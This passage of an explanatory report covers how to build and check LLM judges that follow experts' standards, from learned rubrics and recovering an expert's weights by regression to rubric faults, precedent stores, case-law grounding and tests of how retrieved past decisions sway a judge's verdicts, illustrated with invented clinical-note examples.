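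Sun and colleagues tested the learned criteria on RubricBench, a collection of answer pairs in which superficial features often mislead judges. A judge agreed with the human preference on 59.0 per cent of the pairs when it used criteria it had written itself for each prompt, 82.8 per cent when it used the learned criteria, and 83.1 per cent when it used criteria that people had written for each prompt. The gap between learned and human criteria was wider on safety questions, where agreement was 83.8 per cent with the learned criteria and 92.5 per cent with the human ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to rare distinctions with high stakes, such as when an answer needs a safety warning.

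Missing jaw pain is one such distinction. The method also used more than 36,000 preference pairs from a general dataset, which is more comparisons than any clinic could get from its doctors. A panel of experts might still use the central idea on a small scale by taking two notes that look equally good, asking which is better, and writing down what separates them.

### Working out an expert's weights from her scores

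With fewer data, a builder can use ordinary linear regression. The expert rates each output on several components, such as completeness and readability, and also gives an overall score. The model assumes that

overall score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + e

where each x is her rating of one component, each w is the weight she gives it, b is a constant, and e is whatever the formula fails to explain. Regression finds the values of b and the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.

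Suppose Dr Costa, one of the doctors in the invented example above, rates four notes from 1 to 5 on two components and gives each note an overall score out of 10.

| Note | Completeness | Readability | Overall score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7.5 |

The two less complete notes average 4 overall and the two more complete ones average 7. Two extra points of completeness therefore add three points to the overall score, so the weight is 1.5. The same calculation for readability gives averages of 5 and 6, and a weight of 0.5. The constant is −0.5. Completeness counts three times as much as readability in these scores, even if Dr Costa believes she cares equally about both.

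Four notes are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to give reliable weights. A common rule of thumb is at least ten outputs for every component. The components also have to vary independently. If the most complete notes are always the hardest to read, regression can't separate the effects of completeness and readability, and the builder needs to find some notes that are both complete and readable and some that are neither. An expert who has already decided that a note is bad may also mark down every component to match, and the weights then mean very little. Having her rate the components before she gives the overall score helps.

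A weighted sum may also be too simple. In Ben-David and Mandel's experiment, linear regression did better than the students' own rules, and neural networks did better than linear regression, which suggests that the students were not just adding up weighted scores.

#### Why a model of an expert can do better than the expert

Psychologists studied such models long before anyone used them to judge AI outputs. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg fitted linear models to the diagnoses that clinical psychologists had made from patients' personality-test profiles. Most of the models were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even formulas that weight every factor equally tend to predict numerical outcomes better than expert intuition does. He thought people are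 good at choosing which information to consider but much worse at combining it.

A model of an expert's judgements can predict outcomes better than the expert because it keeps her policy and drops the noise that arises when, say, she is tired or has just read a much worse case. If what the model drops is unrelated to the true outcome, the model's correlation with the outcome equals the expert's correlation with the outcome divided by the correlation between expert and model. For example, if an expert's judgements correlate 0.40 with the outcome and 0.80 with her model, the model would correlate 0.50 with the outcome.

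Suppose Dr Costa rates the headache note highly for readability and general completeness, then gives it an overall score of 1 because of the jaw pain. Regression treats the low score as an error, but it is the most valuable judgement in the data. To check whether a low score is noise or has a real reason behind it, the builder can ask her to score the same note again some weeks later, without showing her the first score. The score should be low again if she had a real reason, but probably not if it was noise. The notes with the largest errors are worth reading one by one, since they may point to criteria that nobody has listed.

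The older findings have a second limit when applied to AI outputs. Goldberg and Dawes could compare predictions with outcomes, but a builder usually has only the expert's verdict. The builder can therefore use the model to make the expert's standard more consistent, but not to check whether that standard is right.

### When the rubric doesn't decide

If nobody recovers or states the weights, a judge may supply its own. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *silent value completion* for cases where a judge names a winner that the rubric does not determine, without mentioning the extra assumption it needed to do so.

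The paper's example is the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria. A meets two (naming two options and mentioning cost), and B meets the other two (choosing one option and using at most 12 words). If A's criteria are weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. The rubric allows either set of weights, so it doesn't determine which answer is better.

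To see what judges do when criteria conflict, Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact result for each criterion, so the judges had no text to misread. They told the models to choose an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to report the comparison as undecided if the criteria conflicted. All six made no mistakes when one answer was clearly better or the two were equal. When criteria conflicted, they still picked a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of 1,345 cases. Some of those choices changed when the answers swapped places. The 577 that did not change all went to the answer that won on more criteria, even though the models had been told not to count up criteria.

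Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only two of 9,720 judgements on these exact results. Reasoning helped less when the instructions did not say how to settle a conflict. GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, read the actual answers in 400 presentations where the criteria conflicted and named a winner in 176. In 119 of those, it stated no assumption that would justify the choice. When the researchers told it to apply the strict rule, it named no winner in any of the 400. A sentence in the rubric about trade-offs can therefore make a large difference, though the researchers also changed the output format in this test.

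#### Can experts' choices supply the weights?

Pan and colleagues also tried to recover weights from people's choices. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare the same two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and say which is better overall. For each of 80 raters, they took up to four early comparisons in which the criteria conflicted and worked out which weights were consistent with that person's choices. Two of the 80 made choices that no set of weights could explain. For the rest, the recovered weights predicted a winner in 110 later comparisons that the strict rule had left open. The rater had a preference in 106 of these, and the prediction was wrong in 16 (15 per cent). The error rate was 0.7 per cent where one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

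Four choices are very few, and regression on a larger set of scores should do better. But a builder needs the weights only when criteria conflict, and those cases are the hardest to predict. It seems wise to have the judge flag outputs where its verdict depends on the weights, and to send some of them back to the expert.

Even perfect weights can produce wrong verdicts if the component ratings are inaccurate. In another test, Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to each rater's own component ratings, and it disagreed with that rater's overall choice in 0.6 per cent of 2,707 comparisons. When they substituted the average ratings of the other three people, disagreement rose to 28.8 per cent. Part of this difference could arise because people adjust their component ratings to fit the answer they already prefer. Still, a judge that uses Dr Costa's weights with its own ratings of completeness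 may reach verdicts she would reject. The builder should compare the judge's component ratings with hers before concluding that the weights are wrong.

A weighted sum also lets enough good qualities offset any fault. A doctor would reject a note that omits the jaw pain, even if it is well written. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that vetoes and strict priorities need separate rules. Here the rubric should include a rule that a dangerous omission fails the note, whatever its other scores.

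### An instructor's private rubric

Experts sometimes have written criteria that they don't share. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), a set of long professional writing tasks, used such a case to test whether a model can work out the unstated part of a standard. Students on an introductory economics course wrote letters about a higher minimum wage and the automation it might encourage. They had seen a general rubric that covered, for instance, whether they had identified and correctly defined the relevant concepts. The instructor marked with 20 further items, such as whether the letter said that the minimum wage had gone from a non-binding to a binding price floor.

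Eleven language models received the general rubric and information about what the course had covered, and wrote feedback on 100 letters. The researchers compared the problems each model identified with those the instructor identified, using F1, which combines the share of a model's points that were correct with the share of the instructor's points that the model found. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 35.0 out of 100, and the weakest scored 9.7.

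These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The reference was also imperfect, because a model lost marks for pointing out a real fault in a letter if the instructor hadn't mentioned it. But the test shows that even with a general rubric and knowledge of the subject, these models were far from matching one instructor's standard. The private items were easy to put into words, since the instructor had done so. They are what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which can be captured by asking the expert for it.

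Ruan and colleagues measured how much seeing the full rubric helps a model on a different task, writing a statement of facts for a legal case. Three legal experts helped to draw up 41 items that a good statement should contain, which took about eight hours. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 6.2 to 32.5 when its instructions included the items, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 7.9 to 28.6. The models were writing documents, so these figures don't measure how much the items would help a model to judge them.

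Asking a model to write the rubric saves that time but can produce poor criteria. GPT-4o wrote 20 items for judging summaries of legal cases. Ruan and colleagues considered six subjective, five unsuitable or redundant, and three too coarse. One item was whether a legal expert had reviewed the summary, which an evaluator could not tell by reading it.

### Faults in the criteria themselves

For *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had three experts examine 85 rubrics from five sources and sort the rubrics' faults into eight types. Some of the rubrics were written by hand, and others came from automatic methods. The table gives the share of rubrics in each group that had each fault. The examples are invented and apply to clinical notes.

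| Fault | Example | Written by people | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective wording | "The note is suitably detailed" | 53% | 87% |
| Several requirements in one criterion | "Gives the dose, the next appointment and the warning signs" | 26% | 60% |
| No source to check against | "The dose is correct", with no reference | 42% | 47% |
| Wrong target, or too rigid | "The note has exactly five headings" | 63% | 20% |
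| Missing criterion | Nothing about symptoms the note leaves out | 47% | 37% |
| The same requirement twice | "Lists allergies" and "names drugs the patient can't take" | 26% | 23% |
| Little difference between good and bad outputs | "The note is in English" | 21% | 40% |
| Easy to satisfy without improving the output | "Mentions warning signs", which a stock sentence would meet | 0% | 13% |

The percentages look like fractions of about 19 and 30 rubrics, so small differences are not meaningful. The larger differences are what one would expect. People more often wrote criteria that were too strict or measured the wrong thing, while generated rubrics were vaguer. Qi and colleagues suggest generating a broad draft and having experts correct it. That is reasonable, although the evidence from dietitians in the previous section suggests that experts should write their own criteria before seeing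 the draft.

A judge was more likely to disagree with human preferences when its rubric had more of these faults, but the correlation was weak (0.16). The number of faults explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in whether judge and human agreed, so reducing faults is no substitute for comparing the judge's verdicts with the expert's.

A well-written criterion helps only if the judge applies it to the output. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for which clinicians had written criteria. An LLM judge marked each criterion as met or not met by a model's answer. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict these verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. It did better than chance, scoring above 0.5 on the usual measures and above 0.8 in some cases, even after they corrected for one verdict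 being more common than the other.

This has a harmless explanation. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a classifier can learn which ones they are without reading the answers. Bagaria and colleagues therefore tested the judge more directly. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer intended to meet it and another intended to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7 per cent of the pairs. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and kept the answer the same, the verdict changed in 16.8 per cent of cases for answers from one model and 32.2 per cent for answers from another.

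The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is old by 2026 standards. Another small model wrote the reversed answers and criteria, so some of the reversals may be faulty. Today's strongest models would probably do much better, but the test is easy to run on any judge. A builder can take a note that meets a criterion, remove the relevant fact, and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, rewriting the criterion or using a stronger judge may help.

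### When to write a criterion down

A written criterion suits requirements that are stable, checkable and agreed. In the invented review of 60 notes, all three doctors might reject any note that omits an allergy the patient mentioned. That requirement is unlikely to change next year, and two people reading the transcript and the note would nearly always agree on whether the note meets it. The builder should write it down and state that any note that breaks it fails.

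Criteria for requirements that change need to be written differently. If doctors expect the treatment plan to follow a guideline, a criterion that repeats today's recommended dose will go out of date without anybody noticing. It is safer to require agreement with the current guideline and give the judge that document.

"The note leaves out nothing important" is stable and agreed, but it fails as a check because it doesn't define "important". The builder can replace part of it with conditional rules, such as the one about fresh water and blood in the urine. For the rest, past decisions on similar notes may guide a judge better than more wording. To test whether the criterion is clear enough, the builder can have two doctors apply it separately to the same 20 notes. If they often disagree, a judge will have the same difficulty.

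Dr Bello requires every note to state when the patient should come back. This is easy to check, but her two colleagues don't require it. Averaging the three doctors' scores would give the requirement a modest weight that matches none of their views. The builder should ask the clinics to decide whether the requirement applies, and leave it out of the shared rubric until they do.

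## Judging new outputs by retrieved past decisions

In the invented example, the review gave the builder doctors' verdicts on 60 notes. The builder can keep these verdicts as precedents and show the judge the most relevant ones each time it reads a new note.

### Prompt, weights or store

Fox considers three places to keep expert judgement. Builders can write it into the judge's prompt as a rubric, perhaps with a few fixed examples. They can fine-tune the judge, which means training it further on the experts' verdicts to change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Or they can leave the judge unchanged and keep the experts' decisions in a *precedent store*, a collection that a program searches whenever a new case arrives.

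| Place | To change the standard | To trace a verdict | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Edit the text | Read the rule, though the judge may not have applied it | Low | Whatever somebody thought to write down |
| Weights | Collect verdicts and train again | No readable link to any past decision | Training first, then cheap verdicts if the model is small | Cases like those in the training data |
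| Store | Add or delete a record | Read the cases the judge saw | A search and a longer prompt for every verdict | Cases that resemble a stored one |

Fox prefers the store of past judgements because a new correction can affect the next verdict, and anyone who questions a score can look up the cases behind it. He also says it is cheaper, but gives no figures. He compared three judges on the same notes. A leading model with a rubric missed most of what mattered, and a more elaborate rubric-based system still missed many serious errors. The judge that received relevant past judgements for each note did substantially better, though he doesn't say by how much. That judge also used the groups of faults he had found beforehand, so retrieval may not explain all of the improvement.

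Fine-tuning has more support than Fox's account suggests. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that correlated an LLM judge's scores with experts' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a very small model, reached 0.83 on clinical summaries, but the studies covered different tasks, so the comparison is loose. Fine-tuning and putting examples in the prompt are both common. Of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 11 fine-tuned a model and 12 put examples in the prompt.

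However, trained judges can go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three open models to pick the correct one of two answers. On mathematics problems, all the judges trained on answers from older models were less accurate on answers from newer ones. Retraining on newer answers consistently helped, so the decline was at least partly due to the old training, even if newer answers are also harder to judge. The judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data. A clinic's trained judge could similarly become less accurate when the clinic installs a new version of its note-writing system. The problems all had fixed right answers, so the study doesn't test what happens when experts change their minds.

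*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that a judge fine-tuned on one task becomes a classifier for that task and loses its ability to generalise. That loss would matter less to a clinic that only needs to judge one kind of note.

Examples in the prompt don't always help. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford and colleagues compared several ways of building a judge for summaries of patient records, using 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review that reports their results, a judge built on GPT-o3-mini agreed well with clinicians (an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect) and took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. But giving GPT-4o and other models several worked examples made them less accurate. Patient records are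 long, so including several in the prompt may make it harder for the judge to find the one it is supposed to assess.

### What a precedent records

A useful record has at least six parts:

- *The case*, meaning the transcript or other material the system worked from.
- *The output*, word for word, with the version of the system that wrote it.
- *The verdict*.
- *The reason*, with any correction. This shows which facts the verdict depended on, and therefore when it applies to another patient.
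- *The date*, so that the builder can find decisions older than a new guideline.
- *The author*, meaning the expert who decided, since Dr Bello and her colleagues apply different standards.

The builder should check the verdicts before storing them, because a model may follow a wrong one. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao (2026) reversed a model's decision on a borderline refund request by changing only the recorded verdicts of three past cases.

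Recording experts' reasons seems to help most when there are few past decisions to retrieve. The software company Databricks compared judges given experts' comments with judges given only scores. Comments worked slightly better with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew.

### Finding similar cases

To search the store, a program needs a measure of how alike two cases are. An *embedding model* turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Programs often compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

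similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is zero. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. The program ranks the stored cases by their similarity to the new one and retrieves the top few, a number usually called k.

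When the fault is an omission, the search has to include the transcript as well as the note. If the program embeds only the note about the tension headache, the closest matches will be notes about other tension headaches, most of which doctors accepted. The jaw pain missing from the note is in the transcript.

Fox wants the search to find cases with the same pattern of failure, such as a warning sign written up as routine, even when the patients differ. But the program has to search before anybody knows whether the new note contains that failure. To address this, a model could list what the note added, changed and dropped, and the program could then search for past decisions about each difference.

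Rejections for serious errors may also be too rare for the search to retrieve. Suppose doctors rejected one stored note in 20 for a serious error, and the search is no better than chance at finding those notes. A set of five retrieved notes would then contain no such rejections 77 per cent of the time, and the judge would mostly see examples of acceptance. The builder can avoid this by retrieving the nearest accepted and nearest rejected notes separately.

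A search always returns k cases, even when the store has nothing relevant to the new note. To set a cutoff for relevance, the builder can ask an expert to mark which retrieved cases are useful for a sample of new notes, then find the similarity score below which cases are rarely useful. Notes whose best match scores below the cutoff should go to an expert, whose decisions are then added to the store to fill the gap.

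### Case law grounding

Courts have long had to decide whether an earlier case applies to a new one. A court *follows* a precedent when the facts that mattered in the earlier case are present again, and *distinguishes* it when some difference means that the earlier reasoning doesn't apply. A court that distinguishes a precedent can still reach the same outcome for other reasons.

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned this practice into a procedure with three steps:

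1. *Retrieval.* A program finds the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case.
2. *Selection.* A person or a language model marks each of the 15 as a precedent to follow or as one that doesn't apply.
3. *Decision.* The program adopts the most common decision among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, the closest precedent among the tied decisions wins.

In the language-model version, GPT-4 Turbo received the new case together with one past case and its decision, and labelled only whether the past case was relevant. It did this separately for each of the 15 past cases.

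The researchers tested the procedure on two kinds of decision. The first was whether to keep or remove a comment in one of three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour in personal conflicts. The right answer was the moderators' actual decision. The second was how toxic a social media post was on a scale from 1 to 5, as judged by two groups of people who had seen toxic posts online. Only one group had also been the target of such posts. The right answer for each group was its average rating, rounded. The human judges were 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers. For comparison, other participants and the same language model made the decisions using the communities' published guidelines or written instructions for rating toxicity.

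The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each method was than the written rules. "Not significant" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Group | Language model, bound by its selected precedents | People, bound by their selected precedents | People, free to decide after reading the precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, not targeted | 23.6 | 16.7 | Not significant |
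| Toxicity, targeted | 20.8 | 19.1 | Not significant |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.9 | 23.3 | Not significant |
| r/Games | 32.9 | 16.0 | Not significant |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 10.6 (not significant) | 3.3 (not significant) | 20.0 |

These gains are large, but some are based on very few decisions. People in the r/Coronavirus test judged a single batch of ten comments, and those in the r/Games test judged two batches. A strict correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. Three of the language model's four gains meet that standard, and at most one of the human gains does.

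The written rules were also a weak baseline. Moderators often apply norms that a community's guidelines don't mention, and the precedents came from the same moderators whose decisions counted as correct. The experiment is good evidence that a sample of a group's decisions contains information missing from its public rules. Chen and Zhang didn't compare precedents with a rubric drawn from experts' own comments, or test rules and precedents together. Their participants were community members and crowd workers with no professional standard to apply, so the size of the gains may differ for doctors or lawyers.

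#### How many precedents?

Chen and Zhang also recalculated the results with fewer retrieved cases. Accuracy levelled off at around three cases for one group and five for another, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. Results were erratic with only one or three cases, probably because a small change in the ranking could push the only useful precedent off the list. No single number of cases suited every group, and results for neighbouring numbers did not differ significantly. A builder can choose a suitable number by leaving some of the experts' decisions out of the retrieval set and testing several numbers on them.

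#### Binding and illustrative precedents

In four of the five groups, precedents made people more accurate only when the procedure bound them to the precedents they had selected. When people read the same 15 cases and then decided for themselves, they were not significantly more accurate than people who had read the rules. They may have fallen back on their own preferences, which differed from the group's. In the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, people did better when they were free to decide. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's unusual tolerance of borderline comments may partly explain the difference, though they say they lack the data to test this.

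With a language model, they tested only binding precedents, because they could not fit all 15 cases and the new one into a single prompt. Current models accept much longer prompts, so somebody could now test precedents as illustrations, which the model reads before reaching its own verdict. This would be worth doing because Fox's judge and the systems described below use precedents that way.

An auditor can also trace a verdict further when precedents are binding, because repeating the count shows exactly which past decisions produced the result. If the precedents are only illustrative, the auditor can see which ones the judge read, but not whether the judge used them.

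A judge that is bound by past decisions needs a way to abstain when none of them is relevant. Chen and Zhang's procedure adopted the decision of the closest case even if GPT-4 Turbo had marked all 15 cases as irrelevant. That may be tolerable for comments on video games, but a judge of clinical notes should report that it has no precedent and pass the note to a doctor.

### A scored example for every task

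The simplest way to make sure a precedent is relevant is to have an expert score an answer to the same task. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for a set of professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and education. Each task has its own rubric, usually with 15 to 40 yes-or-no criteria. For each task, experts marked one GPT-5 answer on every criterion and gave a reason for each mark. Senior experts then checked the marks. When the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores another model's answer to that task, its prompt includes the rubric and the marked answer.

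The researchers at ByteDance compared the judge's preferences with the experts' and subtracted the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement, which gave 52 per cent. If there were no ties, the judge agreed with the experts 76 per cent of the time. The researchers say this is significantly better than a judge without the example, but they don't give that judge's figure, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

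Expert time was the main obstacle. Marking took so much labour that only 245 of the collection's 1,346 tasks have an expert-scored example. This approach can't work for a clinic's daily output, because no consultation happens twice. It would suit a fixed test set, such as 60 recorded consultations that the builder runs through every new version of the note-writing system.

### Borrowing criteria from similar cases

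A store can also hold criteria. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) uses HealthBench's collection of health conversations. For each new conversation, the program finds the 20 most similar ones. A language model, Qwen3-14B, uses the criteria that physicians wrote for those 20 to generate criteria for the new one.

To test the generated criteria, a second model scored human-written answers to 300 conversations twice, once with those criteria and once with the physicians' own. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. It separates the runs in which Qwen3-14B reasoned at length before writing the criteria from those in which it didn't, because reasoning affected the results.

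| What the model had to go on | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.426 | – |
| Criteria from random conversations | 0.466 | – |
| Criteria from similar conversations | 0.495 | 0.545 |
| Fine-tuning on physicians' criteria | – | 0.457 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.331 | – |

With reasoning, examples of any kind raised the correlation by 0.040, and choosing similar ones added another 0.029, so searching for them helped a little. Without reasoning, retrieval did clearly better than fine-tuning. Of the studies described here, this is the closest to a direct comparison between retrieving past decisions and training a model on them. The results favour retrieval, although the researchers tested only one fairly small model.

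One conversation came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. Without examples, the model wrote sensible but general criteria about urgency and safety. With retrieved examples, its criteria included practical steps, such as monitoring mother and baby while they waited for transfer. Retrieval reduced the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed from 56 to 41 per cent, by the paper's measure of similarity. That is still a large share, and any missed criterion could be important, such as one about jaw pain. Retrieval also produced more duplicates, such as one criterion that rewards an answer for advising transfer and another that penalises it for not doing so. Merging such pairs prevents the same requirement from counting twice.

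### A memory of expert feedback

Databricks' *MemAlign* combines stored guidelines and examples. When an expert explains why an AI judge was wrong, a language model turns the explanation into a general guideline. The system also keeps notable examples, especially those the judge got wrong. For each new output, the system gives the judge all the guidelines and the most similar examples (five in the company's tests). If experts change their minds, users can delete the outdated records and the system updates its memory.

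Databricks compared MemAlign with programs that automatically rewrite a judge's prompt to match experts' labels. With up to 50 examples, MemAlign took about 40 seconds and $0.03 to process the feedback, while the other programs took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. However, searching the memory can add 0.8 to 1 second to every verdict. On examples it had not seen, MemAlign was more accurate at judging whether answers were correct, and roughly level with the other programs in the other four categories. One of these was safety, for which a health company supplied medical experts' judgements. MemAlign's advantage over a well-tuned prompt was therefore mostly that it processed feedback faster and at lower cost.

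The company also reports that MemAlign often exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on examples it had already received feedback on. MemAlign could look up those examples, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

A second test used long and varied documents. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, had nine judges score data-analysis notebooks written by a Databricks coding tool. Each judge scored one aspect of the work from 1 to 3. Experts also scored 50 notebooks and gave short reasons. The researchers let each judge learn from about three-quarters of these notebooks and tested it on the rest, rotating which notebooks they held back.

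The average gap between judge and experts fell from 0.68 to 0.18 for how the notebook trained its model, from 0.56 to 0.13 for how it used the model, and from 0.47 to 0.05 for how it handled missing data. The other six aspects showed no significant change. Some of the samples were probably small, since not every notebook had missing data to handle. The missing-data figures would result if the number of one-point disagreements fell from nine to one across 19 notebooks.

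The team then removed the retrieved examples and kept only the guidelines. For missing data, the improvement disappeared. The judge of experiment logging had started close to the experts, with a gap of 0.06, but without the examples its gap was 0.40. The researchers had expected the opposite, because 50 notebooks seemed too few to contain good matches. This complicates the finding by Yoshida and colleagues that a learned rubric was more useful than three similar past comments. Their model had to predict what a reviewer wrote, whereas these judges had to choose a score, which may be easier with scored notebooks for comparison.

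MemAlign did not help with data exploration, the aspect on which the human graders differed most. The gap there grew by 0.13, which could be chance, and removing the examples may have helped. If two experts have decided similar cases differently, a store of their decisions will pass the disagreement on to the judge. Databricks ran both tests itself and sells products that include MemAlign. According to MLflow's documentation, *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, the software may still change.

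### An invented example: five decisions about headaches

In another made-up example, a man of 67 tells his doctor that he has had a headache since about the weekend, that his scalp hurts when he combs his hair, and that he had to miss a bowls match. The AI system's note says he has had a probable tension headache for five days and should take paracetamol. It mentions neither his scalp nor the match. A tender scalp with a new headache at his age is another warning sign of giant cell arteritis, so a doctor would reject the note. The program searches the clinics' store of past decisions and returns five.

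| Past case | Similarity | Doctor's verdict and reason | Use in the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 29, migraines since her teens. The note omits that brushing her hair hurts her scalp | 0.88 | Accept: this happens in every attack and changes nothing | Distinguish |
| Woman of 61, new headache. The note omits jaw pain on chewing | 0.84 | Reject: over 50, a new headache with this symptom may be giant cell arteritis, which needs treatment the same day | Follow for the scalp |
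| Man of 59, headache. The note turns "since about the weekend" into "five days" | 0.82 | Accept: no clinical difference | Follow for the dates |
| Woman of 66, headache. The note omits a missed choir practice | 0.79 | Accept: no bearing on cause or treatment | Follow for the match |
| Man of 72, new headache. The note omits a brief loss of sight in one eye | 0.77 | Reject: possible giant cell arteritis, with his sight at risk | Follow for the scalp |

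The judge should distinguish the new case from the most similar past case. The two notes are very alike because both patients have a sore scalp and both notes leave it out. But the woman in the past case is 29 and has had the same symptom for years. The doctor's reason for accepting her note depends on those facts, so a judge that copied that decision for the new patient would accept a dangerous note.

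A vote among all five precedents would also accept the note, by three to two. If the judge distinguishes the first case, the vote is tied at two each. Chen and Zhang's rule breaks the tie by following the closest remaining precedent, the jaw pain case, and rejects the note. That is the right answer, but the margin is small. The rule would have accepted the note if the case about dates had scored 0.85.

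The two remaining acceptances show that the dates and the missed match don't matter, but they have no bearing on the scalp. A clinical note can be mostly right and still contain a dangerous error, so the judge should apply each precedent only to the difference it concerns. The verdict then follows from the rubric's rule that a dangerous omission fails the note, however many other differences are harmless.

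None of the five precedents rejected a note for leaving out a tender scalp. To apply the jaw-pain precedent, the judge has to rely on the reason the doctor gave. If she had written only "jaw pain missing", the judge would have had to use its own medical knowledge to connect jaw pain with a tender scalp. A strong model can probably do that for a well-known disease, but it has no such knowledge of a clinic's private policies.

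The builder can ask the judge to write down, for each precedent, which relevant facts the two cases share, which differ, and whether the differences affect the recorded reason. Chen and Zhang asked GPT-4 Turbo only about relevance and similarity, which makes it easy to follow a case like the young woman's by mistake. An auditor can check a sample of the judge's explanations with a doctor. The auditor should also count how often the judge sets aside past rejections and how often it sets aside past acceptances, because a judge that sets aside rejections much more often may be lenient.

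Once a doctor has confirmed the verdict, the builder can add the man's case to the store, where it will be a closer match for the next patient with a tender scalp. Verdicts that no expert has confirmed should stay out, since the judge would otherwise treat its own mistakes as precedents.

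## Testing what retrieved decisions do to a verdict

The judge in the headache example rejected the new note because a doctor had rejected an earlier one and explained why. If somebody had mistakenly recorded her rejection as an acceptance, the search would have returned the same five cases, and the judge might have accepted a dangerous note. A builder therefore needs to know how strongly retrieved decisions affect a verdict and which part of them matters. The most detailed evidence so far concerns refunds and claims.

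### Changing the decisions and the facts separately

Researchers call the decision recorded in a precedent its *label*. Yao changed the labels and facts of precedents separately while keeping the new request the same. One member of the team paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Steam, Airbnb and the US tax authority, and wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, decided each request four times without precedents, and the researchers kept the 65 that it sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

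For each request, the same person wrote six near-copies by changing between one and five details. Under the policy, the facts supported approval in three near-copies and denial in the other three. The model then saw the policy, the request and one group of three near-copies. The researchers had marked that group APPROVE, marked it DENY or left it without a decision. They told the model to apply the written rules to the facts of the request. They ran each combination six times per request because the model's answers varied.

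One request came from a customer who had bought a game on Steam nine days earlier and played it for three hours before an update removed the online co-op mode advertised on the shop page. The policy guarantees a refund within 14 days and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to the company's discretion. The three near-copies with facts that favoured denial involved a purchase of in-game currency, a player banned from the game, and a game bought 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours. The model approved the customer's refund in none of six tries when these cases were marked DENY, and in all six when they were marked APPROVE. In one explanation for an approval, it cited "similar past cases". It approved the refund in one of six tries when given no precedents, and in none when given the three cases without their decisions.

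The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests. Without precedents, it approved 55.1 per cent.

| Decision marked on the precedents | Facts support approval | Facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 38.5 points in one column and 44.9 in the other. The label effect is the average of the two, 41.7 points (95 per cent interval 31.3 to 52.0). For a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the label effect was 32.7 points (22.2 to 41.9).

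The precedents' facts had the opposite effect. When the precedents had no labels, DeepSeek approved 26.2 points less often (12.8 to 40.0) if they deserved approval than if they deserved denial. For Luna, the difference was 21.0 points (9.5 to 35.4). The models may have compared the new case with the precedents, so that three hours of play seemed long when three other customers had played for less than two.

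Precedents with correct labels also lowered the approval rate, to 44.1 per cent when the label was APPROVE and 28.7 per cent when it was DENY. A store without mistakes may therefore still change the verdicts on close calls.

### Is the effect of the facts a correction?

The model might have been right to approve less often. Near-copies that clearly qualify for a refund could have shown it what the new request lacked. If so, the drop in approvals should appear mainly among requests that deserved denial.

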